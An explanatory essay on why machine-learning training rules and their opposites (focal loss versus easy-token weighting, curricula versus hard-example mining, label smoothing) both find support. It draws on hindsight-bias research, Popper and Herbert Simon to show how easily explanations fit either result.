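# When a training rule and its opposite both seem justified

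## What does it mean for a training rule and its opposite both to look justified?

A training rule is a rule of thumb about how to train a machine-learning model, such as giving hard examples more weight or showing the easy ones first. Researchers usually publish such a rule with a reason for it and results in which it beats ordinary training. For many of these rules, someone has also published the opposite rule, with a different reason and supporting results.

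Focal loss and its later inversion are a clear example of opposite rules that both look justified. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) trained a program to find objects in photographs, where empty background can outnumber objects by a thousand to one. To keep the easy background from dominating training, they gave more weight to examples that the model predicted poorly. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained language models with less weight on words to which the model gave low probability. They write that their method "inverts the weighting philosophy" of focal loss, and they attribute the reversal to a shift from models that learned too little to models that memorise too much. Each team beat ordinary training in its main experiments.

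Both teams could be right, and photographs and sentences may still be similar enough to compare. Working out what follows from the teams' opposite rules takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Basic terms

A model here is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into a prediction. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1.

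Training lowers the loss in small steps called gradient updates. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, uses the gradient to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss on them, and moves all the parameters a little that way. The learning rate scales the length of the step, and a weight scales one example's share of the update. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) expresses many training methods for language models as a single formula, the sum of −w log p over the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gives a token and w is the token's weight. Ordinary training sets every w to 1. Many of the disputes in this field are about what w should be.

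A hard example is one with low p, meaning that the current model gets it wrong or gives it a low probability. Studies also measure hardness in other ways, such as by sentence length or by how late in training a model gets the example right, so the measure needs to be stated each time. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own top answer. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

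Three forms of training come up often. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. The other two are kinds of preference learning, which uses preference pairs, meaning two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. A developer can first train a separate reward model on the pairs, or can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

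Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the version of reinforcement learning common for language models to a loop in which the model answers a set of questions, people or a program label each answer good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the labeled answers. The update looks much like a supervised one, except that the model produced the outputs itself instead of being given them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm of this type, the model gives several answers to a problem and the update reinforces those that score above the group's average. A problem's success rate, p, is the share of the model's sampled answers that the checker marks correct.

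### Two examples under different weights

Suppose a batch contains a hard example with p = 0.1 and an easy one with p = 0.9. Focal loss, in its simplest form, weights each example by 1 − p, so the hard example gets 90% of the total weight and the easy one 10%. Ordinary training gives both a weight of 1, so each gets half the total. The 2025 rule weights each example by p, so the hard example gets 10% and the easy one 90%, the reverse of the focal loss split.

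But −log p is not neutral to begin with. Its gradient, taken at the model's raw score for the right answer, has size 1 − p. As Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, explain, the push towards a token grows as the token's probability falls. Ordinary training therefore already pushes nine times as hard on the hard example as on the easy one. Multiplying each weight by this built-in factor gives the shares of the actual push:

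| Weight on the usual loss | Share of weight, hard / easy | Share of push, hard / easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 90% / 10% | 99% / 1% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% |
| 1 + p | 37% / 63% | 84% / 16% |
| p | 10% / 90% | 50% / 50% |
| p / (1 − p) | 1% / 99% | 10% / 90% |

(The arithmetic treats the weight as a fixed number during the update. Wu, Zhou and colleagues define their rule that way. Focal loss as published lets the gradient run through the weight as well, which shifts the shares by a point or so.)

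### Kinds of opposite

Only the bottom row reverses ordinary training. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments with this reversal, using the loss log(1 − p).

The weight p instead makes an example's push proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and small near 0 and 1. If a third example at p = 0.5 were added to the batch, it would account for 58% of the total push, leaving 21% for each of the other two. So the rule that people describe as favouring easy tokens favours those with middling probabilities, and results that support the rule may be evidence for favouring middling tokens rather than easy ones.

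The weight 1 + p comes from "inverse focal loss", which *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) describes as having the opposite logic to focal loss. The full weight is (1 + p)^γ. At γ = 1, the hard example still gets 84% of the push, against 90% in ordinary training, so training still favors it, but less strongly. At γ = 3, the largest push moves to p = 0.5. The same name can therefore cover different kinds of opposite, depending on γ, which a summary of the method may well leave out.

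There are more than two ways to prioritize training examples. Zhou and Wu (2021) describe four in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*: favoring easy examples, hard ones, medium ones, or both easy and hard ones. In their analysis, the right weight for a difficulty level is the share of the data that should be at that level divided by the share that is. Hard examples therefore need extra weight when a data set has too many easy ones, and both easy and hard examples need it when there are too many of medium difficulty.

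None of these rules trains the model to avoid an example. Li, He and colleagues point out that a weight of zero or more can change the size of a token's effect on the model but can't reverse its direction, so a model trained with less weight on hard examples still learns from them, but more slowly.

### Four situations that look alike

A training rule and its opposite can both look justified for four different reasons. Nobody may have tested one direction against the other, so both arguments merely sound right. Each rule may work under its own conditions. Both may beat ordinary training for a reason unrelated to direction. Or the two rules may serve different goals. Later sections cover which of these reasons applies to each case and which kind of opposite it involves.

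It is easy to come up with an untested explanation for a training rule or for its opposite, because the same observation can support both. Suppose a training answer contains a token to which the model gave a very low probability. Li, He and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model may have been unsure, in which case the token carries new information, or it may have had good grounds for preferring another word, in which case the token is noise. The first possibility suggests giving unlikely tokens more weight, and the second suggests giving them less. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020), which covers methods that order or select training data by difficulty, calls the idea that harder examples are more informative an assumption that is hard to verify.

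Two fine-tuning projects used opposite rules, yet both explained their results by saying that small grammatical words deserve less attention. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) applies focal loss to machine translation for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language, on the grounds that articles and pronouns, which the model already predicted with confidence, drowned out the rare suffixes. Wu, Zhou and colleagues used the opposite rule and found that the least likely tokens after training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, which they think a model need not fit closely. The small words were the easy tokens in the first project and the hard ones in the second. Both teams had experimental evidence, but a third team could not use either explanation to predict whether small words will be easy or hard in its own data.

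Sometimes both rules work, but under different conditions, and the condition that determines which one works is called a moderator. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared the usual loss with a loss weighted by p on tasks that differed in how much the model already knew. They measured this prior knowledge by the average probability the model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. On mathematics, that average was about 0.8, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average score of 36.5 with the weight p, against 22.7 with the usual loss. On puzzles built from figfont lettering, it was about 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% with the usual loss and none with the weight p. On medical questions, the average probability was in between, and the two losses gave nearly the same results.

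Mathematics and lettering puzzles differ in much besides prior knowledge, so the stronger evidence is that the preference also moved towards p when the team kept the data fixed and only enlarged the model, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The moderator may still need a more precise description. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the weight p can win when the data are too difficult for their amount, which seems slightly at odds with its collapse on the puzzles.

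Gains unrelated to the rule's direction are harder to spot, because the results tables look just as good. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (Weber, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) traces one source of such gains to Adam, a widely used algorithm for making gradient updates. Adam divides a short-memory average of recent gradients by the square root of a long-memory average of their squares. If gradients grow during training, the short-memory average rises sooner and the steps get longer, as if the learning rate had been raised. Any ordering of examples that puts small gradients before large ones will have this effect.

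They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases. With a low learning rate, accuracy after 750 steps was 84.2% when training started with easy examples and 77.8% when it didn't. With a well-chosen learning rate, the easy-first order did worse after 750 steps, at 79.5% against 87.6%, though its runs varied a lot, and both reached about 90% by the end of training. In a companion experiment on images, the team took a learned weighting scheme and replaced each example's weight with its batch's average, so that all examples in a batch counted equally. The benefit remained, but it disappeared when they set Adam's two moving averages to decay at the same rate.

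Comparing both rules with a random order can show whether the order matters. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders, with the training set growing over time in all three. On standard benchmarks the three did about equally well, and the researchers attributed any benefit to the growing training set. When they shortened the training or corrupted some labels, easy-first helped and hard-first did not, so whether the direction matters can depend on the setting. It can also depend on how success is measured. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order matched the curriculum's best score at most steps but was far less stable, and at one point it produced no working model in fifteen attempts.

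A random control can also provide evidence for ordering. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides preference pairs into nine groups and trains on them in stages. Models trained on random groups scored 8.08 on average, compared with 8.15 for ordinary DPO and about 8.28 for groups ordered by one measure of difficulty. Staging alone cannot explain that gain, but the random control does not show how the reverse order would have done.

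A reinforcement learning experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, gives a more extreme warning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even deliberately incorrect rewards helped this model, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. The review considers it an open question which of three rival explanations is right: a limit on update size amplified the model's existing habits, test problems had leaked into its earlier training, or the model was simply strong.

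*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further and replaces the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. With coin-toss rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. If coin tosses can do that, then one team's ten-point gain from favouring hard problems and another's from favouring easy ones would not contradict each other, because neither would be evidence about which kind of problem to favour.

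The last case is a rule and its opposite that serve different goals. Suppose model A solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while model B solves each 48% of the time. A has the better average success rate, 50% to 48%. But if each model gets eight attempts per problem, and a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, B solves 99% on average and A about 78%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both measures, the pass rate for a single attempt and pass@k for k attempts. A rule that favours hard problems may look good by pass@k and poor by pass rate, and its opposite may show the reverse.

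Researchers have similarly reported that both focal loss and inverse focal loss improve calibration. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues cite an argument that focal loss curbs overconfidence during training but may suppress information about which examples were difficult, which a later correction step needs. If so, a team that uses the model as trained and a team that corrects it afterwards could want opposite rules while agreeing on the facts.

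Often nobody chose the goal. Davis and Recht show that the weights in common reinforcement learning algorithms determine it implicitly. The plainest algorithm maximises the average success rate, a method that trains only on correct answers maximises roughly the logarithm of the success rate, and GRPO maximises roughly the arcsine of its square root. They see no reason to prefer the others to the plain average. The choice matters only while the model still fails on some problems. For a flexible enough model trained all the way to the optimum, they observe, it would make no difference, because answering everything correctly is best for every one of these goals.

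## Why do a claim and its opposite so often both sound right?

People can usually find a plausible reason for a claim about a complicated system, and another for the opposite claim. Social scientists studied this well before anyone trained a language model, partly because critics kept telling them their findings were obvious.

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study of the attitudes of US soldiers in the Second World War. As Yudkowsky (2007) recounts in *Hindsight Devalues Science*, Lazarsfeld listed findings that sounded like common sense, then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite. A reader's comment under the post quotes a psychology textbook that gives three of these reversed findings. Soldiers from the countryside supposedly had higher morale in basic training than soldiers from large cities, because farm life had accustomed them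 to hard work and early mornings. Black soldiers were supposedly less keen than white soldiers to become officers, because prejudice left them little chance of promotion. And soldiers in Europe supposedly wanted to go home more during the fighting than after it, because they were in danger of being shot.

In fact, city soldiers had higher morale, Black soldiers were keener to become officers, and soldiers were more eager to go home once the war was over. According to the textbook, students who heard the real results quickly explained those too. The last result is easy to explain, for instance, because soldiers may not want to abandon their friends in combat, and that reason disappears when the fighting stops.

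The demonstration has two weaknesses. One item on the list was that Southerners coped better than Northerners with a tropical climate. Another reader of the post looked up the passage Yudkowsky relied on and found only that Southerners were no more likely to adjust, which is no difference rather than a reversal. A third reader suspected that someone had picked the examples to make the point. The list does show that a false claim can sound obvious, but we can't use it to estimate how often claims that sound obvious are false.

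### Experiments with reversed findings

Daphna Baratz tested the idea in a 1983 Stanford study, which Yudkowsky describes. Baratz showed college students pairs of supposed research findings, one true and the other its opposite. One true finding was that people spend a larger portion of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students rated both the true findings and their opposites as what they would have predicted.

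Townsend (1995), in *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, ran a similar test with 220 students of educational psychology, some of them experienced teachers. They judged 16 findings about classroom teaching, half real and half false. They were as likely to predict the false findings as the real ones, and the experienced teachers responded much like the others. Students tended to agree more with a finding when it came with a plausible supporting statement.

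Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, asked 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area to rate how obvious 12 findings were. According to Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Wong gave people either the actual outcome or its opposite, with or without an explanation, and the explanations made outcomes seem more obvious. So an explanation can make a finding seem more obvious without helping the reader tell whether it is true.

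The educational psychologist N. L. Gage used two studies of this kind to defend education research against the charge that it restates the obvious. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) reports Gage's own example, the seemingly safe claim that students learn more of a subject if they spend more time on it. Around 1900, Joseph Mayer Rice had found that extra time for spelling lessons did not improve spelling. All these experiments concern human behaviour, which everybody has opinions and anecdotes about, so they don't show whether machine-learning researchers predict results in their own field any better.

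### How knowing the result changes the reasons

A researcher who explains an experiment usually knows how it came out. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, measured how that knowledge affects judgment. Students in Israel read a roughly 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending.

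One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. With 20 English-speaking students in each group, the average estimates included these:

| Ending given to the students | Probability of British victory | Probability of Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every comparison, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

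The ending also affected which facts students thought mattered. A separate set of students rated the importance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. Those who believed that the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", presumably because officers who learn caution go on to win. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those given no ending gave it 4.28. The account contained facts that could explain either victory, and students gave more weight to the ones that fitted the ending they believed.

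Fischhoff concedes that this shift could in principle be reasonable, since a person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. The shift is harder to justify in his second experiment, where he told 80 students a supposed ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of uninformed students. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

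FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations between informed and uninformed judgments. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Pinto (2024), who reported the other failure, also looked at depressive symptoms and describes the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may not be independent.

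Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran the experiment most similar to reading a research paper. All participants read a study's design, but only some learned its result. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the bias but did not remove it. FORRT's entry for *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, again by Chen and colleagues, which succeeded with 608 people and an effect size of 0.40.

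Munnich and colleagues then looked for the same bias in 112 online workers and then in 166 psychology students, and found little of it. Participants had to explain an alternative outcome just before giving their ratings, and the team speculates that this may have removed the bias. If so, writing down the case for the opposite rule before judging a result might help too, although Slovic and Fischhoff had only partial success with a similar method.

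The number of reasons people look for may also matter. In an experiment by Sanna and colleagues (2002) that Munnich and colleagues summarise, people thought about an alternative ending to the same Gurkha war. Those who had to produce two thoughts considered that ending more likely, while those asked for ten considered it less likely. The proposed explanation is that two thoughts come easily and ten do not, and that people take the ease as a sign of truth. The short justification at the start of a paper is more like producing two thoughts than ten.

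People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it is discredited. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1980) in which participants explained data showing either that risk-taking made firefighters better or that it made them worse. Participants kept believing the conclusion they had explained, even after the experimenters told them the data were fake.

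Even if the hindsight effect is small, the main point largely holds, because Townsend's participants could not tell true findings from false ones.

### How much an explanation gains from a result

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some theories were popular because they could explain everything. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation (redirecting his impulses towards something admirable). A follower of Alfred Adler, a rival psychologist, could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either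 theory couldn't explain.

Admirers took this as the best argument for the theories, but Popper came to see it as their weakness. He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which astronomers could use to calculate that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the 1919 photographs had shown no displacement, Einstein's theory would have been in serious doubt.

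Probability theory can measure how much a result supports a theory. A theory's odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A new result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. An explanation that fits either result equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds do not change. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, writes that anyone "equally good at explaining any outcome" has "zero knowledge". He learned this, to his embarrassment, after explaining an event that someone in a chat channel had described but that had never happened.

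Now suppose a theory predicts a direction. It gives a 90% probability that a certain change will improve accuracy, while without the theory the probability is 50%. One success multiplies the theory's odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises a 10% chance of being true to about 17%. Five independent successes multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the 10% to 68%.

| Type of prediction | Probability of success if true / if false | Multiplier, one success | Multiplier, five successes |
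|---|---|---|---|
| Fits either result | equal | 1 | 1 |
| Leans towards one direction | 0.6 / 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Firmly predicts one direction | 0.9 / 0.5 | 1.8 | 19 |
| Same, but most changes help anyway | 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.8 |
| Predicts a narrow numerical range | 0.9 / 0.05 | 18 | about 1.9 million |

With the firm directional prediction, a failure lowers the odds by a larger factor than a success raises them. One failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. Four successes and one failure multiply the odds by only 2.1, so leaving out the failed experiment would make the evidence look five times as strong as it is.

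A correct directional prediction is weak evidence for a theory, even when the prediction is honest, because a worthless theory has a fair chance of being right about the direction. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this complaint about psychology in 1967. Any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost any measure, so with enough data a researcher will nearly always find a difference, and about half the time it will be in the predicted direction. Collecting more data therefore makes a bad theory more likely to pass. By contrast, better measurement makes a wrong numerical prediction more likely to fail, because near misses are easier to detect. In the table, one successful narrow numerical prediction provides about as much evidence as five successful directional ones.

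The fourth row is probably the most important for training rules. A new method may tend to beat ordinary training whether it follows a rule or its opposite, perhaps because the inventors tuned it more carefully or because it happens to lengthen the early training steps, as in the experiments of Weber and colleagues. Success is then likely even if the theory behind the method is wrong. Five successes provide only as much evidence as one would otherwise, and supporters of the opposite rule can find five too. The calculation also assumes that the successes are independent. Five gains on the same pretrained model may share a cause, in which case they provide less evidence than five independent gains.

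If a rule improves accuracy by ten points in a careful experiment, that is evidence that the rule works in that setting, even if the explanation for it is weak. The result doesn't support the researchers' explanation if they would have explained a ten-point loss just as easily. A result can support an explanation written afterward if that explanation made the result more probable than the opposite. But outsiders can seldom tell what the researchers would have written had the experiment gone the other way, and a prediction recorded in advance removes that doubt.

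### When both proverbs are useful

Two contradictory proverbs can both be good advice. "Look before you leap" suits a person buying a house, and "he who hesitates is lost" suits one crossing a busy road. When both are good advice, they conflict because they are missing the conditions under which they apply, and a researcher who adds those conditions can keep both.

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon attacked the management theory of his time. He complained that almost every principle of administration has an equally plausible principle that contradicts it. He remarked that Newton would not have added much to science by announcing that particles of matter either attract or repel each other.

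Simon's clearest case is about how many people should report to one manager. Experts advised a small number, say six, so that the manager could keep control. They also advised having few levels of management, so that decisions would not be delayed by passing through many of them. But a large organisation with few people under each manager must have many levels. To illustrate, Simon sets out two proposals for reorganising a small health department, each persuasive when read alone. The first would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve an overloaded health officer. The second would abolish those two posts because they cause delay and keep trained staff from inspecting and nursing.

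Both sides are right about the drawbacks. Giving each manager few subordinates does create red tape, and giving each manager many does weaken control, so the useful question is how many a manager should have. Advocates of a small number had proposed three, five and even eleven, without explaining how they chose the figure. Yudkowsky's "zero knowledge" seems too harsh here, because a person who understands both drawbacks knows a good deal about organisations, though not enough to choose between the two proposals.

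Simon found a different fault in the principle, accepted by administrators, that specialisation improves efficiency. One plan gives each nurse a district and all the nursing in it, while another gives some nurses the schools and others the tuberculosis cases. Both plans specialise, the first by place and the second by task, so the principle can't help anyone choose between them. "Focus on the hard examples" can be just as unhelpful until someone says how to measure hardness.

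Simon thought that almost everything in the old principles was worth saving, provided that people treated them as considerations to weigh and not as laws. Closet space matters in a house, for example, but nobody should design a house to maximize it. He approved of recent writers' efforts to specify when each principle applied, but noted that they offered no data to support those conditions. That fault is harder to fix, because conditions can conflict just as proverbs do. If people should look before leaping when the stakes are high and not hesitate when time is short, a surgeon in an emergency faces both conditions at once.

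In Popper's example, the Freudian account gives a condition for each outcome. Repression leads a man to drown a child, and sublimation leads him to rescue one. But if the analyst infers the repression from the drowning, the condition is only another name for the result. It is useful only if an observer can measure it before the man acts. Popper therefore wanted analysts to agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theory.

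It is also easy to find a condition after the fact that seems to explain why studies disagree. Two studies with opposite results will differ in dozens of ways, and any of those differences could be offered as the explanation. More studies help, but less than one might expect. Suppose that six studies split three against three, and that some irrelevant condition has a 50% chance of holding in each study, independently of the others. There is a 1 in 32 chance that it holds in all three studies on one side and none on the other. A reviewer who checks twenty such conditions, independent of one another, has a 47% chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern.

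Li, Qiu and colleagues proposed a model's prior knowledge as the moderator for fine-tuning. This avoids the Freudian problem because they measured prior knowledge before training began. Anyone can measure it for a new data set and predict which loss will work better, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

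## Should a classifier learn more from hard examples or from easy ones?

The preference for hard examples spread in the 1990s with a method called boosting, and the preference for easy ones became popular after 2009 under the name of curriculum learning. Supporters of hard examples argue that an example the classifier gets wrong may contain something it has yet to learn, while supporters of easy ones argue that it may have the wrong label or be too advanced for the classifier at that stage.

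### Learning from mistakes

Boosting builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones. It trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the examples that classifier got wrong, trains another on the reweighted data, and so on. All the classifiers then vote on the final prediction. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, the latest mistakes always get half of the total weight. If the first classifier gets 10 of 100 examples wrong, those 10 go from 10% of the weight to 50%, and each counts nine times as much as an example it got right. The second classifier therefore can't do well by making the same predictions as the first.

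Hard example mining instead uses some examples in full and ignores the rest. A program learning to find objects in photographs can compute the loss on many candidate regions, then update the model only on the few with the highest loss, so that it doesn't train on easy regions such as blank sky.

Focal loss replaces that choice with a smooth weight. Lin and colleagues multiply the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, which gives −(1 − p)^γ log p. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary loss. At γ = 2, an easy example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and a hard one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. Suppose that a photograph contains one hard object and a thousand easy patches of background:

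| Loss | 1,000 background patches (p = 0.9) | One object (p = 0.1) | Object's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 2.30 | 2% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 64% |

With this loss, the detector RetinaNet outperformed every earlier detector, including slower systems that first pick out likely regions of a photograph. Favouring hard examples makes more sense when the easy ones are that numerous and the labels are mostly right.

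### Starting with what is easy

Human teachers usually start with easy material, and Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed doing the same for machines. Their method, curriculum learning, shows the model easy examples first and harder ones later. They hoped the model would learn faster and perform better in the end.

Self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010, uses the model's own loss to identify easy examples, so nobody has to choose them beforehand. Each round of training uses only the examples whose current loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises from round to round. With cross-entropy loss, a threshold of 0.69 admits examples where the model assigns the correct class a probability p above 0.5, and a threshold of 2.30 admits those with p above 0.1. This is the reverse of hard example mining, at least until the threshold is high enough to admit every example.

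One argument for learning more from easy examples is that hard ones may be mislabelled. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", any good classifier will get it "wrong", so boosting keeps adding weight to it, while self-paced learning leaves it out until late in training. The other argument is that a correctly labelled example may be useless for now, as a page of calculus is to a child who can't yet multiply.

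Experiments did not settle the question. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur list several, some on machine translation, in which showing the hardest examples first worked as well as a curriculum or better. They also list others, including those of Bengio and colleagues, in which it worked worse.

### When the order matters

They began their own large study by checking whether difficulty is a stable property. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 142 combinations of network design and training method. Networks of similar design learned the photographs in much the same order. The team then scored each photograph by how consistently a model classified it correctly after training on random samples of the data that excluded it.

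In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues tested easy-first, hard-first and random orders with 180 schedules for growing the training set. They ran each schedule three times in each order, and also made 540 ordinary training runs. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 results will look good by chance. To account for this, they sorted the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the standard. No order beat that group by a statistically significant margin, and on CIFAR-10 the best average came from a random order.

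Training on easy examples first helped in runs of 1,760 and 352 steps, but not in runs of 17,600. At 352 steps, even adding examples in random order beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small training set.

To test the effect of wrong labels, the team scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, and easy-first won by a wide margin at every level. Under the best schedules at 20% and 60%, the model in effect never trained on the scrambled photographs, so easy-first helped there more by filtering out bad labels than by ordering the examples. The pattern held on larger photographs of food, where easy-first helped with short training and with naturally unreliable labels but not with standard training.

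### How much data there is

Data pruning involves the same choice, but discards part of the data before training begins. Earlier methods kept the hardest examples. One of them briefly trains about ten networks, scores each example by the average size of the networks' errors on it, and keeps the examples with the highest scores. It could discard half of CIFAR-10 without loss of accuracy.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out mathematically when a classifier should learn from hard examples and when it should learn from easy ones. They studied the perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs yes or no depending on the sum's sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained on them. Inputs close to the teacher's boundary between yes and no are hard, and distant ones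 are easy. The team derived the student's error after training on only the hardest or only the easiest part of the data.

Which part to keep depended on the number of examples per parameter. With many examples, the student does better when trained on the hard ones, and with few, on the easy ones. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and the student needs that rough position before the exact position shown by hard examples is of much use. The teacher in this model labels every example correctly, so wrong labels can't explain the advantage of easy examples.

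Sorscher and colleagues present the switch as a prediction that they then confirmed on photographs, using a network trained on pruned versions of CIFAR-10. They think earlier researchers missed it by starting from large data sets. Outsiders can't check whether the team first saw the switch in the formula or in the photographs. Still, a derivation is much harder to fit to a known result than a verbal reason is, and the curves from this one closely match simulated perceptrons. The theory doesn't give the number of photographs at which the switch should occur, so the successful test is weaker evidence than a correct number would have been.

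The two studies reached different conclusions under different training conditions. Wu and colleagues shortened training to imitate very large data sets, which a model may see only once, and found that easy examples should come first. Sorscher and colleagues found that hard examples are worth keeping when data is plentiful, but their student models trained to completion. Their perceptron theory does not cover a model that has plenty of examples but only enough time to see each one once.

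### How confident the model should be

A related dispute is about how confident a classifier should become. Ordinary training aims at a probability of 1 for the given label. Label smoothing lowers that target. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the given label and 0.01 for each of the others. Negative label smoothing uses a rate below zero, such as −0.1, which gives targets of 1.09 and −0.01. No probability can reach these targets, so training keeps pushing the model towards greater confidence.

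*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) reports, from both theory and experiments, that the advantage shifts from positive to negative smoothing as more labels are wrong, whereas earlier work had promoted positive smoothing. This can happen because random label errors have the same average effect as positive smoothing. Suppose that 20% of the labels have been replaced by labels drawn at random from the ten classes. Averaged over many similar examples, the resulting labels are the same as clean labels smoothed at a rate of 0.2, and a rate of −0.25 exactly cancels this smoothing. The cancellation holds only on average, though, and a network large enough to memorise each wrong label may not benefit from it.

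Focal loss has also been used to reduce overconfidence, which large networks tend to show. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports that it left networks better calibrated than the ordinary loss did, with or without label smoothing. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains the effect with an inequality. Focal loss is at least the mismatch between labels and predictions minus γ times the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. Lowering the loss therefore tends to spread the predictions out as well.

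Even a perfect learner would show this effect. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the first class is correct for 90% of photographs of a certain kind. The average ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of 90%. Focal loss is lowest at about 77% with γ = 1 and about 69% with γ = 2, and inverse focal loss at about 95% with γ = 1. So focal loss improves calibration by cancelling existing overconfidence, and inverse focal loss can improve it by cancelling underconfidence.

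With a fixed γ, focal loss corrected overconfidence on some examples but left the model underconfident on others. *AdaFocal* (2022) checks each group of examples against held-out data during training, adjusts γ for that group, and switches to inverse focal loss where the model has become underconfident. It calibrated models substantially better than regular focal loss.

Wang and colleagues (2021) had a different reason for inverse focal loss. They argued that overconfidence isn't a problem if it is corrected later. The usual correction divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99.8% and its answer to another 88%. Halving the scores lowers these to about 96% and 73%, which are still clearly different. If training has already pushed both down to 75%, no single divisor can separate them again. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*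 (2023) likewise describes the inverse loss as a way to preserve such differences.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models are also classifiers, since they choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. Several recent studies have tested easy-first and hard-first training orders on them.

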